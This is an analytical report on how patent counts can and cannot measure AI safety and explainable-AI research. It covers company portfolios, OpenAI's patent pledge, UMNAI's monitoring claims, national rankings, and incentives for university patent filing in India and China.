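The best-known developers of advanced AI models publish a lot of safety research, but none of them is in PatSnap's top 20. Patent vendors and lawyers have counted some of these developers' patents, but none of the counts separates safety patents from the rest.

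OpenAI started patenting late. Sagacious Research's *OpenAI's unconventional IP strategy for ChatGPT* (2024) counted nine granted American patents on 9 August 2024 and said that a search not long before would have found none. The same month, IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024) reported that eleven OpenAI patents and applications had been published that year and that the company was paying for "highly accelerated grant". The blog concluded that OpenAI's reputation for relying on trade secrets was years out of date. Both counts are more than two years old, and when they were made, the 18-month publication rule would have hidden most of what OpenAI had filed since early 2023.

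OpenAI has promised not to use its patents aggressively. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024) dates the promise to 11 October 2024, and the version in OpenAI's *Our approach to patents* (2025) is dated 4 February 2025. The company pledges "to only use our patents defensively", as long as the other party does not threaten or bring a claim against OpenAI, help anyone else to do so, or "engage in activities that harm us or our users".

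The last condition could cover almost anything. In *OpenAI's patent licensing "promise" is not what it seems* (2024), the patent law firm MBHB argues that the exceptions are so broad that the pledge is less of a promise than it seems. For example, if a start-up sold a tool that monitors OpenAI's models and publishes their failures, OpenAI could argue that the publicity harms it and that the pledge no longer applies, even if the start-up had never sued anyone.

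It is also uncertain whether a court would hold OpenAI to the pledge. In Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI's Recent Patent Pledge*, Ghosh doubts that the statement has clear legal backing and notes that OpenAI could still enforce its copyrights, trade secrets and contracts. There is little case law. *OpenAI's patent pledge*, an academic analysis, reports that the High Court in London was the first court to examine how far such pledges bind their makers, in a dispute between Moderna and Pfizer/BioNTech.

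Lawyers who spoke to Bloomberg Law thought OpenAI might be preparing for lawsuits from competitors and patent assertion companies. Defensive patents work much better against competitors. If a rival developer sues, OpenAI can counterclaim that the rival's model infringes an OpenAI patent. Patent assertion companies sell no products that could infringe, so OpenAI would have no counterclaim against them. A patent that OpenAI files for defense may cover what rivals are likely to sell, which may not be what OpenAI's researchers consider most important.

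Two vendors give different totals for Anthropic's patents. Lumenci's *Anthropic Patent Portfolio Analysis* (2025) counts 61 as of 23 September 2025, mainly on networking, software and computer systems. GreyB counts 39, all active, and lists the United States as the main country of filing, followed by Germany and Australia. Neither explains how it matched patents to the company, whose legal name in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is "Anthropic, PBC". The totals may differ because one vendor counted documents and the other counted inventions, or because they searched at different times.

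Lumenci reports that most of the 61 patents were granted or published after 2021, which implies that some are older. Anthropic was founded only in 2021, and an application takes about 18 months to be published, so the older patents are very unlikely to describe Anthropic's own inventions. Either the company bought them or Lumenci attributed another owner's patents to it. If Anthropic bought them, they are evidence of what someone else's engineers were working on. An analyst could find out how many of the 39 or 61 patents concern AI safety without a classifier or a sample, since reading them all would take a few days.

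Google bought the London company DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with its Google Brain research group in 2023 to form Google DeepMind, but databases still treat Google and DeepMind as separate owners. For instance, DeepMind Technologies Ltd. and Google LLC are two of the three leading owners in a PatSnap list of 150 patents on score distributions.

A search for "DeepMind" would miss the inventions that Google Brain's researchers made for Google, although many of those researchers now belong to the same lab. A search for "Google" would find them along with patents on phones, maps and advertising. Google's 1,672 AI patent applications in 2025 cover the whole company, so the figure can't be used for DeepMind alone. An analyst could get a better estimate for DeepMind by matching the inventors on Google's patents with the names on DeepMind's papers, though people move between teams and common names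 cause errors.

Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI but is not its parent company. Adding Microsoft's 35 explainable AI (XAI) patent families to OpenAI's total would credit OpenAI with work that its staff didn't do.

### What ownership can show about investment

A company that files many patents on a subject has at least decided that the subject is worth the cost of drafting and filing them. CSET also treats patents as a signal of what a company wants to bring to market, although it notes that some owners have other motives. Joint filings are decent evidence of collaboration, and stronger evidence than a press release about a partnership. PatSnap found four patent families that IBM filed with MIT and one that Fujitsu filed with BG Negev Technologies, which commercialises research from Ben-Gurion University in Israel.

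It's much harder to infer spending from patents. UMNAI, a small specialist, has 87 families, and Fujitsu, which employs more than 100,000 people, has 84. UMNAI's families may represent most of what it has ever developed, while Fujitsu's are a tiny part of its research. The counts can't show which company spent more on XAI, or how much either spent.

Anthropic is a more extreme case. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock market filing, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, reports that it had raised $141 billion and had committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. Most of that money has nothing to do with safety research, but it indicates the company's size. By GreyB's count, Anthropic's entire patent portfolio is smaller than CVR College of Engineering's 43 patent families in explainable AI.

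The number of patent families per project also varies with legal strategy. An owner that keeps extending a long description, as Quillmark did with its improved tool, can build up dozens of simple families from one body of work, while another owner might put the same material into a single application. PatSnap doesn't specify which definition of a family it uses, so some of the differences between owners may come from how their lawyers divide work into applications.

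Changes over time are open to the same doubt. PatSnap's figures imply that IBM's XAI families fell from about 59 in 2019–2021 to 27 in 2022–2024, but IBM has been filing fewer patents of all kinds. Briefly's *U.S. Patent Applications Plunge 9% After Record High* (2026) reports that IBM has dropped out of the American top ten, and that the data firm IFI wonders whether other companies are following IBM's change of patent strategy and relying more on trade secrets. IBM Research still lists explainable AI as one of its topics. A change in patent policy explains the fall at least as well as a cut in research. An analyst could test the two explanations by calculating XAI's share of all IBM's patents in each period. If the share stayed the same, the fall probably had little to do with XAI in particular.

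Staff numbers are similarly hard to infer from patent counts, because one engineer may appear on fifty patents and a colleague on none. Fang and colleagues identified about 1.5 million AI patents in the United States and China and matched them to nearly 400,000 inventors, or almost four patents per person. These figures cover all kinds of AI, and the ratio for safety patents could be very different.

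Counting the different inventors on an owner's patents gives a better idea of the size of its staff than counting patent families does, but it gives only a minimum, because only people who contributed to the idea in the claims legally qualify as inventors. Quillmark's patent names two engineers in Toronto, but not the radiologists who checked the alerts or the programmer who connected the tool to the hospital's scanners. It also doesn't record how long the engineers worked on the idea.

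## The industries and technologies the patents cover

A patent can belong to two industries, its owner's and the one where people would use the invention. If SR University had patented Quillmark's monitoring tool, the patent would belong to education because of its owner and to healthcare because of its use.

*Owning the Intelligence* sorts AI patents granted from 2010 to 2023 by the owner's industry. It links the patents to a database of companies and identifies each owner's main business by its code in NACE, the European industry classification. The central sectors were information technology, manufacturing and education. These results cover AI of every kind, and about 17% of the patents had no information on the applicant. The owner's industry is also a weak guide to where the technology is used. A university's patent on reading X-rays counts towards education, and Quillmark's could count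 towards leasing or business services because its listed owner is a Dublin subsidiary that only holds patents.

A patent's front page has no field for the industry of use, but the title gives a rough idea. Trea's listing for the explainability code, G06N 5/045, shows 30 American grants and 30 applications from the first seven months of 2025.

| Owner | Owner's business | Title | Likely use |
|---|---|---|---|
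| Abiomed | Heart pumps | Systems and methods for predicting patient health status | Medicine |
| Kyndryl | IT services | Artificial intelligence assisted sports strategy predictor | Sport |
| Aveva | Industrial software | Interactive guidance system for selecting thermodynamics methods | Process plants |
| SAS | Analytics software | Systems, methods, and graphical user interfaces for mitigating bias | Any industry |
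| JFE Steel | Steel | Factor inference device | Probably steelmaking |

Finance stands out in this sample, with six of the 30 grants belonging to Capital One, American Express, Discover, the accounting firm PwC and two sellers of financial software, Intuit and ZestFinance. American law requires lenders to tell people why they were refused credit, so lenders have a reason to want models whose decisions they can explain. Only two grants are clearly medical: Abiomed's and one from Enlitic on checking the quality of medical scans. The sample is too small and too American to represent XAI patents in general. Four titles appear among both the grants and the applications, so the 60 documents probably represent no more than 56 inventions.

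Trea gives each document a broad subject label, and 59 of the 60 are labeled as computing. The other, Enlitic's patent, is labeled as medical. A search for medical patents by label would therefore miss Abiomed's.

About a dozen of the titles mention explanation or interpretability, and there may be more because Trea cuts long titles short. A few name other safety problems. The SAS patent is about bias, and Tazi AI Systems has one on keeping a model "stable and robust" while it continues to learn. Bosch has applied for a patent on checking whether the tools that explain a model can be trusted.

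### Techniques and uses in the classification codes

PatSnap's search for explainable AI covers far more documents, and PatSnap breaks the results down by IPC class. These are the eight largest.

| Class | Subject | Patent records |
|---|---|---|
| G06N | Computing based on specific models, including AI | 5,665 |
| G06F | General data processing | 1,777 |
| G06Q | Business, commerce and administration | 1,236 |
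| G16H | Healthcare informatics | 1,136 |
| G06V | Image and video recognition | 633 |
| G06T | Image processing | 601 |
| A61B | Diagnosis and surgery | 576 |
| H04L | Transmission of digital information | 545 |

Some of these classes describe a technique and others a use, so one patent can belong to several. For example, a patent might cover a tool that marks the area of a chest X-ray that led a model to report pneumonia. Examiners could assign the patent to G06N for the model, G06V for image recognition, G06T for image processing, G16H for the medical software and A61B for the diagnosis. It would then appear in five of the eight rows.

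PatSnap gives this as the reason the class totals can exceed the number of families. It can't be the only reason, because G06N alone has 5,665 records, which would be impossible if each of the 5,644 families found by the search counted once per class. A family with documents from several patent offices apparently adds several records. Quillmark's family has four published documents and codes in two classes, so it could add four records each to G06N and G16H.

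The table therefore can't show what share of XAI inventions concern healthcare. Dividing the 1,136 healthcare informatics records by the 5,644 families gives 20%, but that compares records with families. Adding the A61B records would count many of the same patents twice. PatSnap gives healthcare informatics an "8% share", but only of what it calls the top white-space candidates. If 1,136 records are 8% of that set, the set contains about 14,200 records, again far more than the number of families. The table does support a rough ranking, in which business and healthcare are about level and each has nearly twice as many records as image recognition.

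PatSnap calls healthcare and image recognition "under-served" because they have few patents compared with G06N. This comparison isn't useful, since almost any XAI patent can carry a G06N code and any single use will look small beside that category. A better comparison would be between healthcare's share of XAI patents and its share of all AI patents. If the first were larger, healthcare would be getting proportionally more attention in XAI than in AI overall.

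PatSnap also breaks down seven of the leading owners by code. Among these seven, two universities have the most visible healthcare work. SR University has 45 records under G16H 50, the code for medical data, and Vellore Institute of Technology has 39. PatSnap marks the other five, including IBM and Fujitsu, as "absent" from that code, but this may only mean they have too few records to show, since the smallest number anywhere in the breakdown is 15. It lists IBM, Fujitsu and UMNAI only under the general AI codes, which would fit methods that a hospital, a bank or a carmaker could all use.

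The business total needs the most caution, because it includes the 77 records from Strong Force VCN.

### What UMNAI's claims cover

Trea's sample includes UMNAI's *Behavioral prediction and boundary settings, control and safety assurance*, a patent granted in July 2025. Its title doesn't name an industry, but the opening pages of an earlier American patent with the same title, granted to UMNAI in October 2022, are mainly about vehicles and drones. UMNAI cites fatal accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot in 2016 and an Uber car in 2018, as well as five accidents with Watchkeeper, a British army drone.

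UMNAI explains such accidents using a safety framework by McDermid, Jia and Habli (2019). According to the framework, designers analyse a system for the world as they imagine it, but the actual world it operates in is different. UMNAI proposes putting limits inside the model and changing them as the surroundings change.

Claim 1 covers a method with the following steps:

1. Take a model with internal coefficients, the numbers that help determine its output, and a set of limits. At least one limit depends on the surroundings that the system has detected.
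2. Update that limit to match the surroundings.
3. Compare each coefficient with a limit and determine whether it is closer than a set distance.
4. Identify "events" from the limits and these comparisons.
5. Identify triggers that link events to actions.
6. Carry out at least one action and at least one feedback action.
7. Output an interpretation of the model, including the impact of one or more of its nodes.

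The test in step 3 is |c − L(e)| < d, where c is the coefficient, L(e) is the limit in surroundings e, and d is the set distance.

Suppose a self-driving car's model gives keeping up with traffic a coefficient, or weight, of 0.48. When the car detects ice, the software lowers the coefficient's upper limit from 0.8 to 0.5. The coefficient is now within the set distance of 0.05 from the limit, which sets off an event, and a trigger slows the car. A feedback action then reduces the coefficient, and the engineers receive a report on which node had the most influence.

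A competitor generally infringes a claim only by doing everything in it. A rival could therefore avoid infringement by using fixed limits, watching only the model's outputs, or leaving out the interpretation. However, claim 1 is not limited to vehicles. If the software in an insulin pump carried out all seven steps, its American maker would need UMNAI's permission just as a carmaker would. An analyst who sorts patents by their descriptions would probably put this one under transport, even though the claim covers any industry.

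UMNAI's other independent claim, number 26, covers a system rather than a method. In place of the interpretation in step 7, it requires that the coefficients indicate how much each input contributed to the result and that the feedback actions can update them. A rival who left out the interpretation would avoid claim 1 but might still infringe claim 26.

The claim that Quillmark ended up with also covers monitoring, but it protects something quite different.

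| | UMNAI, claim 1 | Quillmark, main claim |
|---|---|---|
| What the method examines | Coefficients inside the model | The model's results |
| Standard of comparison | Limits that depend on the surroundings | Earlier results |
| Response | Any action, plus a feedback action | Withholding results until a radiologist has looked |
| Explanation required | Yes | No |
| Industry | Any | Medical diagnosis |

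The application in *Ex parte Mittal*, the American case about data drift, proposes retraining the model instead. All three inventions would count as AI monitoring, but a company could use any one of them without infringing the others.

UMNAI's claim 1 combines monitoring with explanation. Verification appears only in dependent claims, which add conditions to claim 1 and therefore cover less. Claim 7 adds checking the model with a formal logic. Claim 24 adds a rule that a person sets and checking the interpretation against a specification of desired behaviour. A company that sold only mathematical proofs about neural networks would infringe neither claim. Claim 22 adds use in privacy-preserving systems, virtual reality or the metaverse. An analyst who searched all 30 claims could file the patent under explanation, monitoring, verification or privacy, but the independent claims support only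 the first two.

*Behaviour modeling, verification, and autonomous actions and triggers*, another of UMNAI's American patents listed on Justia, focuses more on verification. According to its abstract, the invention models and verifies how a machine-learning system behaves, to make sure it meets its safety specifications. It also monitors the probability of certain paths through the system in real time, during training and use.

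The basic tool for this work is a finite state machine, which UMNAI defines in the boundaries patent as a set of states, a set of permitted inputs, rules for moving between states, a starting state and one or more final states. A simple machine for a car might have the states "clear road", "obstacle ahead" and "braking". Verification could prove that no path leads from "obstacle ahead" back to "clear road" without passing through "braking". Monitoring would track how the car moves between states in use. If "obstacle ahead" normally led straight to "braking" 98% of the time and the figure fell to 70%, something would be wrong. This example shows the general technique rather than the scope of UMNAI's claims.

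The same invention shows how an actual company uses the rules that Quillmark followed. Its first American filing was on 28 August 2020, and its international application was filed on 27 August 2021, one day before the 12-month deadline (European Patent Office, 2023). The European publication followed in July 2023.

### The Chinese figures for April 2022

There seems to be only one published breakdown of patents by safety problem, and it is more than four years old. It provided the April 2022 shares mentioned earlier: 63% for privacy protection, 10% for interpretability and 6% for fairness. Long, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI*, took these figures from a 2022 report on the trustworthy AI industry by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute whose name they also translate as the China Academy of Communications Research.

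Other patent counts make it even less likely that these are shares of all AI patents worldwide. Thomas and Murdick found more than 150,000 AI patent families up to March 2020, and a tenth of those would be more than 15,000. PatSnap's search found only about 1,100 explainable AI (XAI) families from 2017 to 2021. CAICT may have defined interpretability more broadly than PatSnap, but probably not broadly enough to find fourteen times as many families.

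CAICT's total may include only patents on stability, interpretability, privacy protection and fairness. *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices* (Wang, 2023), a set of slides by a CAICT researcher, presents these as four "rulers" for judging whether an AI system is trustworthy. Stability here means resistance to malicious attacks. The shares for the other three add up to 79%, so patents on stability would make up the remaining 21%. Wang gives no patent figures, so this is an inference, but it would explain why the three shares are so high.

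Even with that denominator, the shares are hard to use. Long and colleagues don't specify whether the shares are of patent families, applications or grants, or whether the privacy protection category includes every patent on federated learning.

The figures are also out of date. Long and colleagues link the small number of patents on interpretability and fairness to the early stage of the research, but about four-fifths of the XAI families in PatSnap's search date from 2022 or later. No newer study seems to have repeated the breakdown. The growth in XAI patents doesn't show that their share has risen, because patents on privacy and resistance to attacks may have grown just as quickly.

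### Language models and AI agents

Most XAI patents still seem to concern systems that predict, classify or recommend. In Trea's sample, only one of the 60 titles mentions large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. That title is from a Cisco application on classifying the ways these models fail. Another title, from an IBM patent on how the agents in a multi-agent system score their confidence in an answer, mentions agents. Computer scientists have used "agent" for decades to mean almost any program that acts with some independence, so IBM's patent may not involve a language model.

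Part of the reason is timing. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and many of the patents granted in early 2025 were probably filed before then. The applications in Trea's sample are a better test. They were published between February and June 2025, so under the 18-month rule the new inventions among them date from the second half of 2023, though continuations can be older. Cisco's is still the only one of the 30 whose title names language models, but others may use them without naming them in the title. NEC's application on "verifying complex sentences" with AI, for example, could well use one.

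Older methods also appear in more recent applications. PatSnap features an application from a company called BAST, published in June 2026, for a system that makes recommendations and explains them. The system combines decision trees, which work through a series of questions, with Bayesian inference, which updates probabilities as evidence comes in. Its explanations use SHAP values, a technique from 2017 that divides the credit for a prediction among its inputs.

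UMNAI's claim 1 could in principle cover language models, since a dependent claim lists natural-language text among the data that the method can process. But it fits them poorly, because the method checks coefficients inside the model against limits, and companies that use a language model over the internet usually cannot access its coefficients. The claim also would not cover a monitor that reads an AI agent's commands and blocks one that would delete a database, because such a monitor checks only the agent's actions.

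Some patents do address the newer systems. *Military vets patent hallucination-resistant, explainable AI technology* (Mitchell, 2025) reports on a patent from Data², a company led by military veterans. A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. BriefGlance's *Lone Star's 'Vigorous AI' Patent Aims for Trustworthy AI Decisions* describes an American patent on coordinating many specialised agents, each with a different objective, to reach a single decision that people can understand and audit. Lone Star, a Dallas analytics company, is targeting defence, energy and healthcare. The article is based on the company's own announcement, and the agents could be components of a decision system rather than autonomous language models.

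Searches for explainability are likely to miss many patents of this kind. A method that stops an agent from obeying instructions hidden in a web page might get a classification code for computer security, and its claims might never mention explanation. To find it, an analyst could search the claims for terms such as "prompt injection", "hallucination" and "large language model". Results for "large language model" would need the most checking, since many patents use a language model to summarise documents or write software without addressing any of the model's failures.

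## Country rankings and the incentives behind filings

A country's patents can mean applications filed at its patent office, inventions by people who work there, or patents whose owners are based there. Rankings usually use one of these definitions, and some don't specify which. Quillmark's monitoring tool shows how much the choice matters.

| Counting rule | Country credited |
|---|---|
| Office of first filing | United States |
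| Every office of filing | United States, Japan, China |
| Where the inventors work | Canada |
| Where the listed owner is based | Ireland |
| Where the parent company is based | Canada |

The OECD recommends using the inventors' country to measure where research happens. The large AI counts below all go by patent office or by owner instead, so they give only indirect evidence of where the inventors work.

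Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence patent applications* (2025), a chart based on data from Georgetown's CSET, assigns each patent family to the country of its first application. It would therefore count Quillmark's tool as American. According to the chart's notes, many patents filed in the United States have inventors from elsewhere. In the ranking by Fang and colleagues, five of the ten largest owners of AI patents from the US patent office are Japanese or South Korean: Canon, Samsung, Sony, Fujitsu and Toshiba.

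Foreign applicants file a much smaller share of the applications at China's office. In its March 2026 update, the Japan Patent Office found that Chinese applicants filed 91.3% of the core AI applications in China from 2014 to 2023, where "core" means applications under G06N, excluding quantum computing. Counting by office therefore probably inflates the American total more than the Chinese one.

Counting patents by owner can also mislead, because the listed owner may be a subsidiary. *Owning the Intelligence* counts AI patents granted from 2010 to 2023 both ways.

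| Country | By listed owner | By parent company |
|---|---|---|
| China | 220,463 | 207,678 |
| United States | 80,371 | 76,676 |
| South Korea | 38,054 | 38,285 |
| Japan | 36,436 | 38,976 |
| Germany | 6,971 | 7,530 |
| Cayman Islands | 1,753 | 11,862 |

Counting patents by parent company moves Japan ahead of South Korea, and the Cayman Islands ahead of Germany into fifth place. Most of the Cayman Islands' rise is probably due to Tencent and Baidu, two of the largest Chinese owners of AI patents, which have holding companies registered there.

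### The baseline for AI patents of all kinds

The most recent national figures cover AI as a whole, with no separate count for safety. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* takes them from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. China had 97,990 of the AI patents granted in 2024, or 74.2% of the world total, up from under 20% a decade earlier. The United States had 15,920, or 12.1%. South Korea had the most per person, with 14.3 patents per 100,000 people, compared with 7.0 in China and 4.7 in the United States. South Korea's rate implies roughly 7,400 patents for its population of about 52 million.

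The best comparable figures for Japan and Europe are the older ones in *Owning the Intelligence*. Counted by listed owner, Japan had 36,436 AI patents from 2010 to 2023 and the European Union had 16,689. The EU had more organisations with at least one AI patent (2,693 against Japan's 2,092), but they averaged about six each, compared with about 17 in Japan. Germany held 42% of the EU's total.

China's lead over the United States varies a lot with the method. The last row in the table below comes from the Japan Patent Office's Japanese-language survey, *AI関連発明の出願動向調査（国際編）* (2025).

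| Source | What it counts | China | United States | China ÷ US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIW | Grants, 2024 | 97,990 | 15,920 | 6.2 |
| Fang and colleagues | Grants by office, 2023 | 183,302 | 48,197 | 3.8 |
| Fang and colleagues | Grants by office, 2010–2023 | 651,629 | 659,504 | 1.0 |
| *Owning the Intelligence* | Grants by listed owner, 2010–2023 | 220,463 | 80,371 | 2.7 |
| Japan Patent Office | Core applications by office, 2023 | 101,459 | 19,336 | 5.2 |
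| Japan Patent Office | Core families by applicant, since 2015 | 441,319 | 52,539 | 8.4 |

China is well ahead of the United States in every count of a single recent year. For 2010–2023 as a whole, Fang and colleagues find the two countries level, while another study finds China far ahead, although both count granted patents. Fang and colleagues use a broad definition of AI that already covered 15% of American grants in 2014 but only 3% of Chinese ones, so the United States built up a large early total. They also credit Canon's and Samsung's American patents to the United States.

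Much of China's lead in AI patents reflects its lead in patents of all kinds. According to WIPO's *Patents highlights*, China's office received 1.8 million patent applications in 2024, more than three times as many as the American office and about half of the world's 3.7 million. China granted almost four times as many patents as the United States, both in AI and overall. Fang and colleagues found that AI made up a similar share of grants in both countries in 2023, 20.5% in China and 21.2% in the United States.

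The United States leads in citations. *Owning the Intelligence* reports that American patents received 47% of all citations to AI patents, Chinese patents 27% and Japanese patents 9%. That is about 14 citations per American patent, six per Japanese patent and three per Chinese patent. CIW puts the American share above 50% in the newer data, and Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* likewise describes China as leading in grants and the United States in "higher-impact patents".

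### Specialisation in safety

Nobody seems to have published a count of AI safety patents by country. The Chinese shares for April 2022 in *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* have no national breakdown, and PatSnap's XAI ranking is by owner. If an analyst did produce such a count, the largest countries would probably come first simply because they file the most patents. A specialisation index corrects for this:

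Specialisation = (country's safety patents ÷ country's AI patents) ÷ (world's safety patents ÷ world's AI patents)

Suppose a country has 300 safety patents among its 10,000 AI patents, and the world has 2,000 among 100,000. Safety makes up 3% of the country's AI patents and 2% of the world's, so the index is 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5. An index above 1 means the country puts a larger share of its AI patenting into safety than the world does.

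The index is easy to distort. If 100 of the country's 300 safety patents turn out to concern factory accidents, its share drops to 2%, the world's drops to 1.9%, and the index falls to 1.05. If all 300 are genuine, but a new subsidy leads companies in the country to file another 10,000 AI patents, none of them on safety, the country's share falls to 1.5%, the world's to about 1.8%, and the index to 0.83. The country then no longer looks specialised in safety, although its safety engineers did the same work.

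*Owning the Intelligence* calculates a similar index for AI's share of all patents. The United States scores 5.15, South Korea 2.09, Japan and the EU 0.86, and China 0.47. These scores measure specialisation in AI, not AI safety, and they depend heavily on how each country's total patents are counted. China's score uses a total of 14.7 million patents of all kinds, while Fang and colleagues count 5.4 million Chinese invention patents for the same years. The larger total may include utility models, a simpler kind of patent that WIPO counts separately. With the smaller total, AI's share of Chinese patents would be about 4% instead of 1.5%, and China's score would rise above 1.

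India scores 4.18, but *Owning the Intelligence* leaves it out of the discussion because the database covers the country poorly. The database contains only 15,256 Indian patents of any kind for 14 years, although India's patent office granted more than 10,000 to Indian applicants in 2024–25 alone.

Both halves of the index also need to come from the same kind of search. The nine Indian universities and colleges in PatSnap's top 20 have 555 XAI families, including applications published up to 2026. *Owning the Intelligence* finds 1,255 Indian AI patents, but counts only those granted by 2023. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 44%, which is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of India's AI patents that concern explanation.

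### India's university filings

Indian universities have strong reasons to file patent applications, whether or not they expect to get patents. ThePrint's *Private universities filed 32x more patents than govt universities* (2026) describes the main ones. Recognised educational institutions can use a faster examination track and get an 80% discount on official fees for filing, examination and renewal. The government extended the discount to private institutions in 2021.

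The Indian government's university ranking, the National Institutional Ranking Framework (NIRF), gives marks for published patent applications as well as granted patents. India publishes applications automatically after 18 months, so a university can earn credit for an application even if the patent office later refuses it.

*India's IP Surge* (2026), by the economist Sunil Mani in The India Forum, uses two imaginary universities and a simplified scoring system to show how counting applications rewards filing more of them. University A files 1,000 applications and gets 20 patents, while University B files 50 and also gets 20. With one point per application and one per grant, A scores 1,020 and B scores 70. The actual ranking includes many other measures and may give patents a modest weight, but a university never loses marks for a failed application.

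University filings have risen steeply. ThePrint reports these figures, which the government gave to Parliament, for financial years that run from April to March.

| Financial year | University applications | University grants |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 19,191 | 816 |
| 2023–24 | 23,413 | 3,335 |
| 2024–25 | 37,679 | 2,721 |
| 2025–26, to 2 March | 49,531 | Not reported |

By March 2026, universities and colleges accounted for 39% of all applications in India, up from 23% three years earlier. The India Forum, citing the patent office's annual report, gives a higher total of 45,776 for 2024–25. The two official figures may be based on different definitions of an educational institution.

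Research spending doesn't appear to have risen in the same way. The India Forum reports that applications of Indian origin from all sources almost tripled between 2020–21 and 2024–25, while research and development spending has stayed at around 0.64% of GDP for years. Like universities, some start-ups have other motives for filing. Patent attorneys describe founders who routinely file a provisional application just before a funding round to impress investors.

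The universities' grant rate, meaning patents granted divided by applications filed, depends on which years are compared. In 2024–25, universities filed 37,679 applications and were granted 2,721 patents, a rate of 7%. Most of those patents must have come from applications made in earlier years, when universities filed far fewer. Dividing the same grants by filings from 2022–23, to allow for a two-year wait, gives 14%.

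Rapid growth in applications can lower a university's same-year rate, which is the number of patents it gets in a year divided by the number of applications it files that year. For example, two universities might each get patents on 30% of their applications, exactly three years after filing. If one files 100 applications every year, its same-year rate is 30%. If the other files 100, then 200, 400 and 800, it gets 30 patents in the fourth year from its first 100 applications. Dividing those 30 patents by its 800 new applications gives a rate of under 4%.

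In ThePrint's comparison for 2024–25, the 50 private institutions with the most filings made 19,540 applications and received 399 grants, a same-year rate of 2%. The top 50 government institutions made 615 applications and received 193 grants, a rate of 31%. Growth in filings probably explains part of that gap.

It's unlikely to explain all of it. Qazi (2026), in *Galgotias University*, collected running totals from the patent office's website.

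| Institution | Published applications | Grants | Grants ÷ applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Institutes of Technology, combined | 10,660 | 6,675 | 63% |
| Lovely Professional University | 7,500 | 219 | 3% |
| Saveetha Institute | 4,830 | 36 | 0.7% |
| Jain University | 3,264 | 30 | 0.9% |
| Galgotias University | 2,297 | 24 | 1% |
| Siksha 'O' Anusandhan | 1,004 | 59 | 6% |

These totals include pending applications, and Qazi notes that spelling variations in the names could change them slightly. Galgotias, a private university near Delhi, provides a fairer test because ThePrint gives its filings for one earlier year. It made 1,089 applications in 2022–23, more than all the Indian Institutes of Technology together. Even if all 24 of its patents had come from that year's applications, its success rate after about three years would be only 2.2%. Some of the 1,089 may still be pending,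 but the Institutes of Technology are very unlikely to end up with a rate close to that.

Galgotias became a national story in February 2026, when it presented a commercial robot dog from China as its own work at an AI summit in Delhi. The university apologised and blamed a staff member who had not known where the robot came from. A member of Parliament then asked whether institutions were filing applications that lacked innovation just to get incentives. The minister neither confirmed nor denied this, and pointed out that every patent has to pass an examination.

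PatSnap's XAI search includes applications, so examination doesn't screen out weak filings before they are counted. A rough calculation suggests that India could quickly come first in such a search. If one in a hundred of the 49,531 university applications in 2025–26 mentioned explainable AI, they would add about 495 families, compared with an average of about 590 a year that PatSnap's search found worldwide in 2022–2024. Ranking credit also gives Indian universities a reason to request early publication, which would bring their newest applications into the results sooner.

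A count of grants could produce a very different ranking. The India Forum cites figures from NASSCOM, the Indian technology industry's trade body, on the 15 largest filers of AI patents in India. The academic institutions among them had been granted patents on 1.1% of their applications, compared with 44.1% for the companies. At those rates, the nine Indian institutions in PatSnap's top 20 would get about six patents from their 555 explainable AI (XAI) patent families, while IBM, Microsoft, Intel and the two Strong Force companies would get about 133 from their 302. This is only an illustration, because NASSCOM's figures cover all kinds of AI and many of the universities' applications are too recent to have been decided.

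A low grant rate doesn't prove that no research took place, since a patent office can refuse an application that records real work, as Japan's office did with Quillmark's application. Other applications may describe a tool that nobody built. Even a careful reader might struggle to tell which kind they are reading, because an application doesn't have to include test results.

### Chinese subsidies and patent quality

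Fang and colleagues summarise a similar criticism of China, that government subsidies and official targets have filled the country's patent total with inventions of little commercial value. If it costs a company 5,000 yuan to file an application and the local government refunds the money, the company may as well file on an idea that it expects to earn nothing. Universities and state-owned firms attract the most suspicion because they are less exposed to the market and may have targets to meet.

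Fang and colleagues tested the argument with share prices. They measured how much a company's share price moved, beyond what would be expected, in a short period around each patent grant. The price should rise if investors think the patent will make money. They applied this method to listed Chinese companies and compared the results with published estimates for American ones. In both countries, AI patents in all seven subfields examined were worth more on average than non-AI patents. The Chinese premium was largest in language processing, knowledge processing and vision.

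This is decent evidence against the claim that Chinese companies file AI patents only to collect subsidies, but weaker evidence that the patents are good. The test compares AI patents with the same country's other patents, so AI patents could carry a premium even if subsidies had lowered the quality of both. Investors might also be reacting more to the news that a company is working on AI than to the invention itself.

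In *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, Stanford's research centre on China's economy (SCCEI) summarises the study and extends the premium to patents held by state-owned firms and universities. The study's conclusion also mentions "non-market actors". Some state-owned firms are listed on the stock market, so the method can cover them, but it can't value universities' patents because universities have no shares.

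For universities, the study relies on citations instead. Fang and colleagues divide each owner type's share of private firms' citations by its share of patents. They scale the three results to add up to 1, so each type would score 0.333 if private firms cited all three in proportion to their patents. The table shows the scores for Chinese AI patents and the citations per patent calculated from them.

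| Owner of the cited patent | Score | Citations per patent, compared with private firms |
|---|---|---|
| Private firms | 0.467 | 100% |
| State-owned firms | 0.321 | 69% |
| Universities and research institutes | 0.212 | 45% |

Fang and colleagues add the two lower scores, get 0.533, and conclude that private firms are more likely to build on the state sector's patents than on each other's. But the sum combines two types of owner and compares them with one. If private firms cited all three types of owner at the same rate, the state sector would score 0.667, so 0.533 means that they cite it less than its number of patents would predict. Private firms cite a university's AI patent less than half as often as they cite another private firm's. In the United States, where institutions score 0.475 and companies 0.525, the equivalent figure is about 90%.

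Private firms in China use some university patents, so these patents are probably not all worthless. But the average university patent appears to be less useful to companies than the average company patent, and this gap appears to be wider in China than in the United States. None of this evidence separates safety patents from other AI patents.

### Grant rates, foreign filings and citations

Analysts who don't trust raw application counts usually look at grants, filings in several countries, or citations by later patents.

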